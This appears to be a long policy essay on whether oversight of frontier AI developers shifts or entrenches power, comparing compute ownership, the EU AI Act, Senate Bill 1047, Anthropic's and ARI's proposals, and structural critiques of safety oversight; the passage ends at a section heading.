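# Does Oversight of Frontier AI Preserve or Change Who Holds Power?

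## Who holds power over frontier AI, and what oversight could change

Frontier AI oversight is any arrangement, private or public, for examining, limiting or stopping what frontier developers do. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Most people who want oversight want it as protection against harm, such as help with biological weapons or a model that its makers can no longer control. But rules against harm also determine who decides what is harmful, who can stop it and who keeps the machines. Opinions differ sharply about this side effect. Some people hold that oversight takes decisions away from a handful of companies. Others think it makes the companies' position seem rightful and so weakens demands to change it, an effect usually called legitimation. Still others expect it to move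 power to the wrong hands, either the biggest companies or the state.

Oversight comes in several forms. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces. For example, around the AI Safety Summit of 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic endorsed five principles that the British government had proposed (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025, *AI Governance at the Frontier*). A disclosure law requires developers to report what they build, how they test it and what goes wrong. In an audit, an outsider checks a model or a company's practices against a standard. A licensing requirement bars a company from going ahead until an authority agrees. This gives the authority blocking power, the legal right to stop the training, internal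 use or release of a model. A treaty binds states to impose limits on the developers in their territory.

Much of the oversight of frontier AI is still voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It found that only a few jurisdictions were beginning to make such practices legal requirements.

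### The developers, their suppliers and the state

Computing capacity ("compute") is the easiest part of this power to measure. The table gives estimates from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. The estimates express capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a standard AI processor, that would supply it.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025, in millions of H100s (90% interval) | Whose hardware |
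|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Presumably that of Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Presumably that of Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own, now SpaceX's |

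The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially wide because Epoch AI is unsure how the parent companies divide their compute between the frontier laboratory, cloud customers and other AI work. OpenAI's interval overlaps heavily with Google DeepMind's, so the order of the first two is uncertain. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five companies in the table together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15%.

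Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. By Epoch AI's count, which misses some chips, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Two of the five leading developers are part of these companies, and two more rent compute from them. The owners could raise prices or favour their own models, and a developer that needs a million chips would have few other suppliers.

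But the cloud companies also need the developers' business. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 26%, 19% and 16% of the cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), and AI services made up about a third of that market. Some developers have also begun to sell capacity themselves. Haranas (2026) reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Anthropic and SpaceX had entered Synergy's top ten cloud providers for the first time.

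Almost no one else can afford to compete at the frontier. *Follow the CAPEX*, an analyst's running tally (Fitzgerald, 2026), puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, with more than $210 billion spent in the third quarter. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives about $220 billion for Amazon and $170 billion for Microsoft. OpenAI, which rents its compute, has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on it this year, according to Epoch AI. A newcomer needs a backer who can spend on that scale, and most such backers already own a competitor or a stake in one.

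Chip makers, above all Nvidia, supply the cloud companies. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. More than half of the data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion, came from the largest cloud operators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

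Governments can restrict all of these companies, and sometimes do. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter excludes sales of data-centre chips in China, where American export restrictions weigh on its business, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion*. The restrictions cost Nvidia sales in that market, but its revenue still doubled in a year. The US Department of Justice has proved in court that Google holds an illegal monopoly in search. State governments matter too, since the leading American developers are mostly in California, whose legislature has passed a law on frontier AI. The legal means of shifting power therefore exist, but resources alone do not explain how far officials will use them.

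### Four kinds of power

Political theorists have long argued about what, besides resources, shows who holds power. Steven Lukes sorted their answers into three dimensions in *Power: A Radical View* (1974).

On the first view, the powerful are those who get their way when interests openly conflict over a decision. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have made the developers of the largest models liable in court for failing to take due care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so its opponents won. An observer who takes this view would list who lobbied for each side and record which side won.

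Lukes took his second dimension from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who pointed out that counting who wins votes misses every issue that never comes to a vote. Whoever sets the agenda has power even without open conflict. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. After consultation, Bengio and colleagues left these out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of capability. Their reason was sensible, since a United Nations panel and others cover the wider ground, but agenda-setting does not require bad faith. A minister who relies on the 2026 edition to understand AI risk will learn a good deal about biological weapons but find copyright outside its scope.

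The third dimension is shaping what people want or think possible, so that no grievance forms. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a charge of this kind in *Artificial Power* (2025). It argues that the companies present their own path, ever larger models on ever more hardware, as "inevitable", and that talk of a race with China and of imminent artificial general intelligence helps to quell objections. Such claims are hard to prove, because showing that someone's consent is manufactured requires knowing what that person would otherwise want, and critics can be as wrong about this as companies. AI Now also reports that public opinion is turning against the technology firms, so any such shaping is far from complete.

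Other theorists add structural power to these three, which a firm has because governments need its investment and expertise. Charles Lindblom gave the classic account in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that officials need jobs and growth, which depend on companies choosing to invest, so officials look after business even before anyone lobbies them. Spending $720 billion on construction could plausibly have this effect. Some companies also make the argument openly. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) notes industry warnings that compliance costs will drive development to laxer jurisdictions, at a time when governments are loosening rules in the name of competitiveness. It is less certain how much leverage this gives companies, because they cannot move a finished data centre and would lose customers by leaving a large market.

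Regulators also need expertise. If nearly everyone who can test a model for dangerous abilities works for its developer, a regulator must take much on trust. Narayanan and colleagues point to a shortage of technical talent in the United States and doubt that the government can build its AI workforce without the political will to attract and keep such people.

### Five questions and a baseline

From these four kinds of power come five questions that one can put to any proposal.

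1. Who defines the danger? This covers which harms count and where the threshold lies, meaning the level of computing power, revenue or capability above which a rule applies. Lukes's second and third dimensions are at work here.
2. Who decides? Somebody chooses whether to train, use or release a given model, and somebody may be able to overrule that choice. This is the first dimension, power in its most visible form.
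3. Who knows? Test results, incidents and plans may stay inside the company or reach auditors, officials and the public.
4. Who owns? The answer names the holders of the models, the chips, the data centres and the profits, and with them much of the structural power.
5. Who can enter the market? A newcomer may face the price of compute, the cost of complying with rules, or a supplier that is also a rival.

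A single proposal can shift some kinds of power over frontier AI and leave others as they were. A licence for models above a certain threshold, for example, would move the release decision at least partly from the company to an authority, which would also see test results it did not see before. The company would keep the same shareholders and data centres. Entry may get harder, because the fixed cost of an application is a greater burden for a small company than for one already established at the frontier. A disclosure law by itself changes only who sees information about the models. A public computing cluster affects who controls computing power and who can enter the field, but not who decides on releases. Even power that shifts on paper may not shift in practice if the industry steers the regulator toward its own interests (regulatory capture).

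So far, this section has compared proposals with how power is held today. A proposal can also be compared with how power would be held without it, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same law. According to Epoch's figures, the five big owners' share of compute rose from 63% to 71% in seven quarters. If it would rise to 79% over the next seven without a new law, and a law held it to 75%, power would be more concentrated than it is now but less concentrated than it would have been without the law.

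Nobody can observe the world without the law, and informed people disagree about what it would look like. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. The AI Now Institute called the boom a bubble in 2025. If it is one, some developers might shrink without any new rule, although AI Now expected the big technology firms to profit from the data centres even then. The evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. Amazon's free cash flow over the past year fell to minus $42.4 billion, and Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $500 billion of market value in a day, as Chittum reported. But the operating income of Google's cloud division more than tripled from a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). AI Now's statement that AI had no profitable uses looks out of date,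 at least for the companies that rent out computing power.

It is also hard to know what would happen "without the proposal". A weak law should be compared with a strong one if it blocked a strong law that might have passed, and with no law if nothing else had a chance. Much of the disagreement over legitimation depends on this guess about politics, which is hard to settle with evidence about AI.

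### Five proposals compared

In November 2025, Narayanan and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared five American proposals for governing AI. They asked of each proposal why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They wanted to find out what would have to be true for each proposal to work, and did not judge which was best.

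Four of the five approaches give primary oversight to government. The exception is OpenAI's 2023 approach, which consists almost entirely of actions OpenAI would take itself. This count depends on CSET's definition of oversight, which is narrower than the one used above and covers maintaining shared infrastructure, supervising the regulatory effort and enforcing compliance. Senate Bill 1047 is a borderline case because it would have left developers to write their own safety protocols and judge the risk of their own models. It counts as government oversight because the state would have issued guidance, run the public infrastructure and enforced the law.

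Here are the same proposals under the five questions, drawn from CSET's summaries.

| Proposal | Who defines the danger | Who decides | Who knows | Who owns | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's approach to frontier risk (2023) | OpenAI | OpenAI, with a deployment board it shared with Microsoft | OpenAI and its outside testers; readers of its published model documentation | No change | Not addressed |
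| *Zero Trust AI Governance*, by three civil society groups (2023) | Congress and federal agencies | Companies, which must show that they comply; agencies enforce | Auditors with full access, and the public | Open to change through "structural interventions" | Competition authority acts against harmful practices |
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, by 24 scholars (2023) | Experts, researchers and consumer representatives who write standards | A licensing authority, above a risk threshold | Regulators and auditors | No change | Licence needed; subsidies for small applicants |
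| California's Senate Bill 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Legislature, then a state agency | The developer first; the attorney general may sue | Attorney general and auditors | No change for companies; a new public computing cluster | Wider access to compute for researchers |
| Framework by four US senators (2024) | Congress | An oversight body that grants licences | The oversight body | No change | Licence needed |

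The five proposals look less alike this way than the count suggests. Only the scholars and the senators include a licence, so only their proposals would let a public body block a release beforehand. The senators named no penalty for breaking their rules, which leaves that power somewhat theoretical in their proposal. All five rely on safety standards or risk management frameworks and want some disclosure by the companies, though OpenAI's version would have informed other laboratories and the public and did not specifically mention the government.

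The proposals also depend heavily on people who may not exist yet. Four of the five assume that the government has the skill for technical tasks such as setting standards, and four assume that there are outside auditors with the capacity and access to do the work. Narayanan and colleagues cite research that found serious obstacles to outside auditing, including auditors who lack independence and audits with a poorly defined scope. If either assumption fails, knowledge shifts back toward the developers, whatever the law provides.

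Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals in their CSET comparison are American and seldom deal with timing. The larger omission is ownership. The comparison examines who uses the tools of governance, but a company can have no part in governance and still own everything it owned before. Civil society groups, including AI Now, proposed structural interventions, which Narayanan and colleagues list in their summary. These are missing from the analysis because it covers only assumptions that at least two proposals share and a couple of unusual ones from OpenAI and Senate Bill 1047. Other work on AI policy has the same gap. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that rules modelled on product safety address particular uses, after companies have settled the design, and focus less on who controls the infrastructure upstream.

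Four of the five proposals would give primary oversight to government. But four, not all of them the same, would leave the companies' holdings unchanged.

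## The case that binding oversight takes decisions away from developers

Most reformers who want binding rules for frontier developers don't propose changing who owns the companies, because they think ownership matters less than who makes the decisions. Suppose a developer finds, halfway through training, that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks. Its executives choose whether to finish the training, use the model inside the company or sell it. They may choose well, but they have investors and rivals to think about, and the people a mistake would hurt have no say. If an outsider gains the legal right to inspect or stop the model, those executives no longer decide alone. Similarly, an airline owns its aircraft but may not fly one that the aviation authority has grounded.

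Some developers make the argument themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people make these decisions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, added that AI will soon be so capable that it may not be safe to entrust it fully "to either governments or companies". This is probably the best version of the case, since it does not require a wise government. If a release needs both a willing company and a willing regulator, a reckless company does harm only when the regulator also fails. (It offers no protection against a regulator who refuses for bad reasons.)

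### What a company can no longer do alone

The mildest duty is to publish a safety framework. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish one and comply with it, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. A company under such a law still writes its own rules, but it can no longer keep them to itself or quietly drop one. The state laws don't require a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, though European law does require developers to reduce the gravest risks of their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, therefore went too far when it complained in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or proposal required adequate practices.

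The framework a company publishes may also not be the one it follows. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the California law, in addition to its existing scaling policy. He takes this as proof that the company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". The separate framework could also reflect ordinary legal caution about a document that carries penalties.

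A duty to report incidents means a company can no longer wait until after a product launch to disclose a near miss in its laboratory. ARI's blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, would add quarterly filings on how much of a developer's AI research AI systems now do, and would require developers to report any material change within four business days. ARI borrowed the format from the reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator. It proposes the filings because the evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is in internal systems, which developers have an incentive to keep private. The filings would be confidential, with public summaries only on safety and oversight, so officials would learn much more than voters.

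Once examiners arrive, a company no longer has the final say on whether it has kept its promises. Under ARI's proposal, federal teams would examine every covered developer from the outset, much as the Federal Reserve keeps standing teams at the largest banks. They would judge both whether a developer follows its own framework and whether that framework is good enough, so a company could keep all its promises and still fail. Accredited private firms might eventually help to check whether developers follow their frameworks, but ARI would never let the government delegate the decision on whether a framework is good enough.

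How much power binding oversight takes from developers depends on whether the examiners understand what they see. ARI concedes that the companies have the deepest expertise, but it expects a shortage of examiners' time to limit the government before a shortage of skill does. That looks optimistic given the shortage of technical talent that Narayanan and colleagues described.

If developers need a licence to release a model, a release no longer goes ahead merely because nobody objects. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and others, proposed such a requirement. In 2026 Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory testing by qualified third parties before release, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The government could then "block or deter" the release of a model that posed unacceptable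 risks in one of those areas.

The aircraft comparison slightly overstates the proposal's strength. An aircraft maker has to satisfy the regulator before it can sell a new type. In Amodei's June version, the developer has to submit to testing, but the government has to determine that the risk is unacceptable. Evidence about new models is often unclear, and in those cases this difference could decide the outcome.

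### Orders to stop

An order to stop overrules the company outright. Under ARI's version, senior officials in offices named by statute could halt the development, internal use or release of a model, or recall one in service. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request on a fast timetable, and would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

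ARI expects officials to use this power rarely, partly because of a less prominent rule in the blueprint. Each developer's framework would have to state the conditions for stopping, and work would halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. Day to day, this rule might constrain a developer more than the emergency order would. Uncertainty would count against the company, whereas in Amodei's June proposal it seems to count in the company's favour.

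Amodei himself went further on 30 November 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called for slower progress. In *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the Japanese outlet Mynavi News summarised the principles as follows.

1. Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
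2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test and audit the models. The authorities can block release, training or internal use under a defined procedure.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
4. A developer waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The regulator can extend the wait.
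5. The authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set capability level without safeguards to match.

In June Amodei had asked only for power over deployment. The move to training matters because a finished model is a risk even before it is deployed. Somebody can steal it, or the company can use it internally, and ARI sees evidence that models reach dangerous levels in internal use before customers use them. The fifth principle also applies outside emergencies. HotAir, in an otherwise scathing column about Amodei, reports that he would not limit blocking to models that pose an imminent risk, and that he prefers blocking to caps on computing power.

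The waiting period shows why a company might want to be bound by law. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that waited 90 days alone could therefore lose most of its lead, but it would lose much less if its American competitors had to wait too. InfoCom reports that Amodei also argues that a single company retreating from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. On this reasoning, a binding rule takes away each company's choice about whether to wait, but it lets all of them wait with less risk of losing their lead.

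Some politicians think even this leaves too much to the companies. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Under his principles, the authorities could block a particular model, but companies would still choose the technology's general direction.

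### Regulating the company instead of the model

These duties are usually triggered by the amount of computing power used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that this is the wrong target. Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet its training almost certainly fell below that threshold. It used extra computing power when answering, which replaced some of the computing power previously needed in training.

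Counting the operations is also difficult. Lawmakers would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. They could instead base the law on dangerous capabilities, but that would in effect regulate developers that look thoroughly for such capabilities and exempt those that do not look.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, rather than to drug makers, whose products seldom become riskier after leaving the factory. Some of the dangers they have in mind do not come from a model, such as a foreign government stealing an algorithm or a developer quietly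 abolishing one of its own internal checks. A regulator with power only over releases could not address either.

Entity-based rules can take more power from developers than release rules can. A company under release rules can keep its other decisions for itself, including how it uses unreleased models, whereas entity-based rules can reach all of them. How much power they shift depends on how strict the duties are, on which Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position. A law that applied to whole companies but required only an annual report would take very little power from developers.

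Later proposals combine compute and financial thresholds. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, written mainly for the US federal government (Anthropic, 2026), starts at 10²⁵ operations. It covers only developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. HotAir puts today's frontier models at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the framework's compute threshold, so the financial condition mostly determines which developers are covered. ARI would set the thresholds at 10²⁶ operations and $100 million a year in training costs.

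### Blocking power that already exists

The European Commission already has legal powers of this kind. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

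The Commission can demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access including the source code. It can then require the provider to comply or to reduce a serious risk, and it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

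A developer that sells in Europe no longer has the final say over whether its model stays on sale there. But it needs no permission to launch, and the AI Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only for its own research is largely outside the Commission's reach. The Commission may also act too slowly. Under a different law, the Digital Services Act, it took almost two years to fine the platform X after opening its first formal case, and a frontier model can be obsolete in that time. The power to order a recall may matter more as a threat, since a developer that risks one has good reason to answer the Commission's questions the first time.

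American law offers less support for this case, though American practice has changed. The Institute for Law & AI reviewed existing federal powers in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the time of President Biden's executive order on AI. It concluded, in short, that the government could not license frontier models without new legislation. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for steering industry, might in theory have let officials reserve scarce chips for companies that met licence conditions, but the institute thought such an aggressive use was unlikely.

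Yet in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme with unspecified criteria. If ARI is right, the reformers' premise that a company alone decides is already partly out of date in the United States. Their case still holds in a different form, because a statute with published standards and court review would leave officials as well as developers with less discretion than June's improvised restrictions did.

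The table puts the European law and the three proposals under the five questions.

| | EU AI Act (in force) | Amodei and Anthropic, June 2026 | ARI, August 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the danger | EU legislature; the Commission can designate models | Statute, in four risk areas | Statute, in five risk areas; the regulator can add more but not remove any | An agency, which sets capability levels |
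| Who decides | The developer launches; the Commission can restrict or recall | The developer trains; the government can block release | The developer, within federal standards; officials can halt work, subject to a court | An agency can block training, internal use and release |
| Who knows | The Commission, and experts it appoints | The agency and outside testers; the public, through risk reports | Federal examiners; the public sees frameworks and some summaries | Regulators and evaluators inside the company; the public learns of serious incidents |
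| Who owns | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Who can enter | Strictest duties from 10²⁵ operations, whatever the company's size | Exempt below the revenue and spending thresholds | Exempt below 10²⁶ operations or $100 million in training costs | Exempt unless at or near the frontier |

### Whether disclosure leads to anything stronger

Reformers who settle for disclosure usually defend it as groundwork for later rules. Amodei gives the fullest account. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that grave risks might come but not what form they would take, so a detailed law would probably have targeted the wrong ones. He cites the company's own safety framework, where following a rigid list of requirements tends to put 95% of the effort into items that turn out to matter little. A statute is also harder to rewrite than a company's framework. He argues that it was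 better to make developers disclose their tests and incidents first, then use that evidence to write precise rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly consider reducing the uncertainty about frontier risks arguably the chief task of regulation for now.

The objection is that the later rules may never come, because once a disclosure law exists, legislators can say they have dealt with AI and companies can point to their filings. The record in the American states gives this worry some support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that covers events up to June 2026, reports that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. But the modest laws may not have displaced the strict bills, which may have failed anyway.

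Even reporting that could lay the groundwork for stronger oversight can be ended. By January 2024, the Commerce Department had begun requiring developers to report safety test results under President Biden's executive order. President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the reporting had led to anything stronger. Because the requirement depended on an executive order, a new president could end it alone.

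Anthropic's record is a fair test of both views. Amodei had "mixed feelings" about Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The company then supported the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, asked for mandatory testing and a veto on releases in June 2026, and by the end of November wanted a veto on training too. Its requests grew stricter within about a year, in roughly the order expected under the incremental argument. If companies back weak rules mainly to prevent strong ones, we would expect Anthropic to have stopped at disclosure.

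It is much less clear that disclosure caused this. Amodei says the situation changed because of evidence from Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skill at finding security flaws alarmed governments and banks. Mythos was Anthropic's own product, and he does not credit anything that a developer filed under a state law. Growing capability would probably have changed his position without Senate Bill 53. Anthropic also judged for itself, each time, when the next rule was due. In June, Amodei wrote "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves" about measures stricter than his own, and five months later he proposed some of them. A company that decides when a rule is due still has a good deal of power to set the agenda, even if it uses that power to ask for limits on itself.

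Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that Anthropic's June proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. American statutes still mainly require frontier developers to disclose information, so we have so far learned about one company's intentions and very little about Congress.

Pre-emption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one, could make the objection true in law. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Trump has urged Congress to supersede state rules on AI, and that Anthropic has asked Congress not to do so without a "rigorous" federal law. Amodei's November essay treats federal law as a floor that states may exceed in most areas. ARI would let compliance with a federal duty satisfy a state one only where the federal duty covers the same conduct and protects people at least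 as well. The danger is that a federal law could require only disclosure and displace state laws that require more. California could not then return to the liability rules of Senate Bill 1047, whatever its legislators had learned from the filings.

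## The case that safety oversight legitimises corporate control

If Congress enacted everything proposed in Amodei's November essay, evaluators would work inside the companies and an agency could block a training run. The same shareholders would still own the models and the same executives would still choose what to build next, but they could say that the government had checked their work. Structural critics, who think the main problem with AI is who owns and directs it, fear that this approval would make private control of AI seem legitimate and leave the public in a weaker position than before.

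### The summit of 2023

The argument took much of its present form around the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The government limited the programme to risks from the most advanced models. Within days, Marsh objected in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions about matters such as welfare payments and credit. He argued that attention brings power and that the summit gave more power to people who already had plenty, though he did not object to studying new risks. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, had defended the programme by saying that nobody had done in-depth work solely on the frontier. Marsh replied that many well-funded organisations, often with ties to technology companies, were already doing so. The people he wanted the government to hear included Kenyan workers who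 had labelled toxic text for ChatGPT for $1.32 to $2 an hour, and residents of Quilicura in Chile, where a Google data centre threatened to worsen a drought.

Marsh also noted that technology companies had spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the European Union, while the European AI & Society Fund, a main funder of civil society work on AI there, spent about €2 million a year on advocacy. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure appears to cover a whole industry's lobbying on every subject, while the second covers one fund. Better-matched figures would probably still show a large gap.

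In *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest* (2024), Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues criticised that autumn's diplomacy on different grounds. Officials had announced a turning point for humanity, then settled for voluntary commitments, codes of conduct without legal force and national safety institutes with few powers. If the officials believed what they had said, these measures were far too weak. Discussion of testing before release also left little room to discuss who sets the agenda, who decides when and where to build the technology, and who gains from it. Leslie and colleagues would treat AI as a global public utility under democratic control. Their criticism doesn't depend on catastrophic risk being exaggerated and, if anything, the officials' response is harder to defend if the risk is real.

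### How the companies become authors of the rules

The writer Tim Scott gave the fullest recent version of the argument in a September 2026 Truthout article, *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. He was responding to two open letters from July 2026. In one, technology companies called for wider use of open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download and modify. In the other, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 people, many of them employees of frontier developers, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development. Scott points out that the two groups, though apparently opposed, both assumed that development would continue, that public institutions would pay for it and adopt it, and that ownership would stay private.

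His case against the second letter applies to frontier oversight generally, and it begins with the definition of danger. People who work at the frontier tend to define danger as what a future model might do, such as help with a weapon or escape human control. Low pay for data workers, surveillance of employees and the loss of jobs fall outside this definition, because they mostly come from systems that work as their owners intend. (One of Scott's own examples fits this badly. He cites wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition matches, most of them of Black people, but a faulty match is a plain malfunction, and ordinary safety testing could catch it.)

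The dangers of frontier AI also make the government dependent on developers, who have most of the specialists, test results and computing power needed to assess them. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) describes a similar loop in British public services, where outsourcing makes the state more dependent on contractors. Its examples include Horizon, the faulty accounting system whose data the Post Office used to prosecute hundreds of branch managers.

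A government that can't judge the danger on its own will ask the companies to help write the rules. This makes the companies what Scott calls "coauthors of the rules meant to restrain them". It doesn't require a conspiracy, and Scott allows that many signatories may be sincere. Even an honest engineer on a standards committee will describe the dangers she knows and suggest the tests she can run.

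Once the tests exist, political argument moves to how strict they should be. It is no longer any participant's job to decide whether private companies should own such systems at all, or whether a town may refuse to have them. The debate also overlooks the workers who review content and probe models for weaknesses, although safety work depends on them. Scott complains that *Pacing the Frontier* asked for no protections for these workers. The public, meanwhile, watches experts and officials manage the danger. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* criticises "AI 2027", a widely read forecast of a race to superintelligence, for treating the public as something for elites to protect.

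In terms of the five questions, Scott's charge is that oversight gives the companies an official role in defining the danger and lets them keep what they own. Officials learn more and may make more of the decisions, but they learn mainly what the companies' tests measure. Universities and small developers may find it harder to enter the field.

Two of these steps are weaker than the others. Dependence on expertise is a matter of degree, and a government can reduce it by hiring. The European Commission can already have its own experts inspect a model's source code. A legislature that passes a law on testing can also still pass one on data workers, so the argument needs some evidence that, in practice, passing the testing law makes the other less likely.

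Scott also follows the scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres in tracing the beliefs behind much frontier safety work to Anglo-American eugenics. These beliefs include longtermism, the view that the far future has great moral weight. The argument about rules does not depend on this historical claim, because the origins of an inventor's beliefs do not affect whether, for example, a test for cyberattack skills is useful.

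### Three claims under one name

People who argue about whether safety oversight legitimises corporate control often mean different things by "legitimises". Some mean that oversight leaves ownership unchanged, others that it draws attention away from other harms, and others that it satisfies people who would otherwise have demanded more. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

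| Claim | What would support it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight leaves ownership alone | The text of the rules | Doubts about the motives of those who drafted them |
| It pushes other harms off the agenda | Less attention, time or money for those harms than they would otherwise have received | A summit or a law that deals only with catastrophe |
| It lowers demand for stronger measures | People who learn of a modest measure want less than similar people who do not | The failure of a strong bill after a weak one has passed |

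The claim about ownership is the easiest to check, and it is true of every law and proposal compared so far except *Zero Trust AI Governance*. Few defenders of frontier oversight would dispute this, since they never aimed to change ownership.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) offers a method for examining the rules more closely, in which a researcher collects every instrument that governs a class of AI systems and records its date, whether it is binding, and whether it creates a duty for an agency or a right for affected people. Frontier AI laws would probably be found to create few rights for affected people. A serious incident report gives a regulator information, but it doesn't by itself entitle the people harmed to anything. This lack of rights seems a better criticism than the fact that ownership stays the same, because a legislature could give people rights against developers without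 taking over any companies.

### Does a modest measure lower demand for a strong one?

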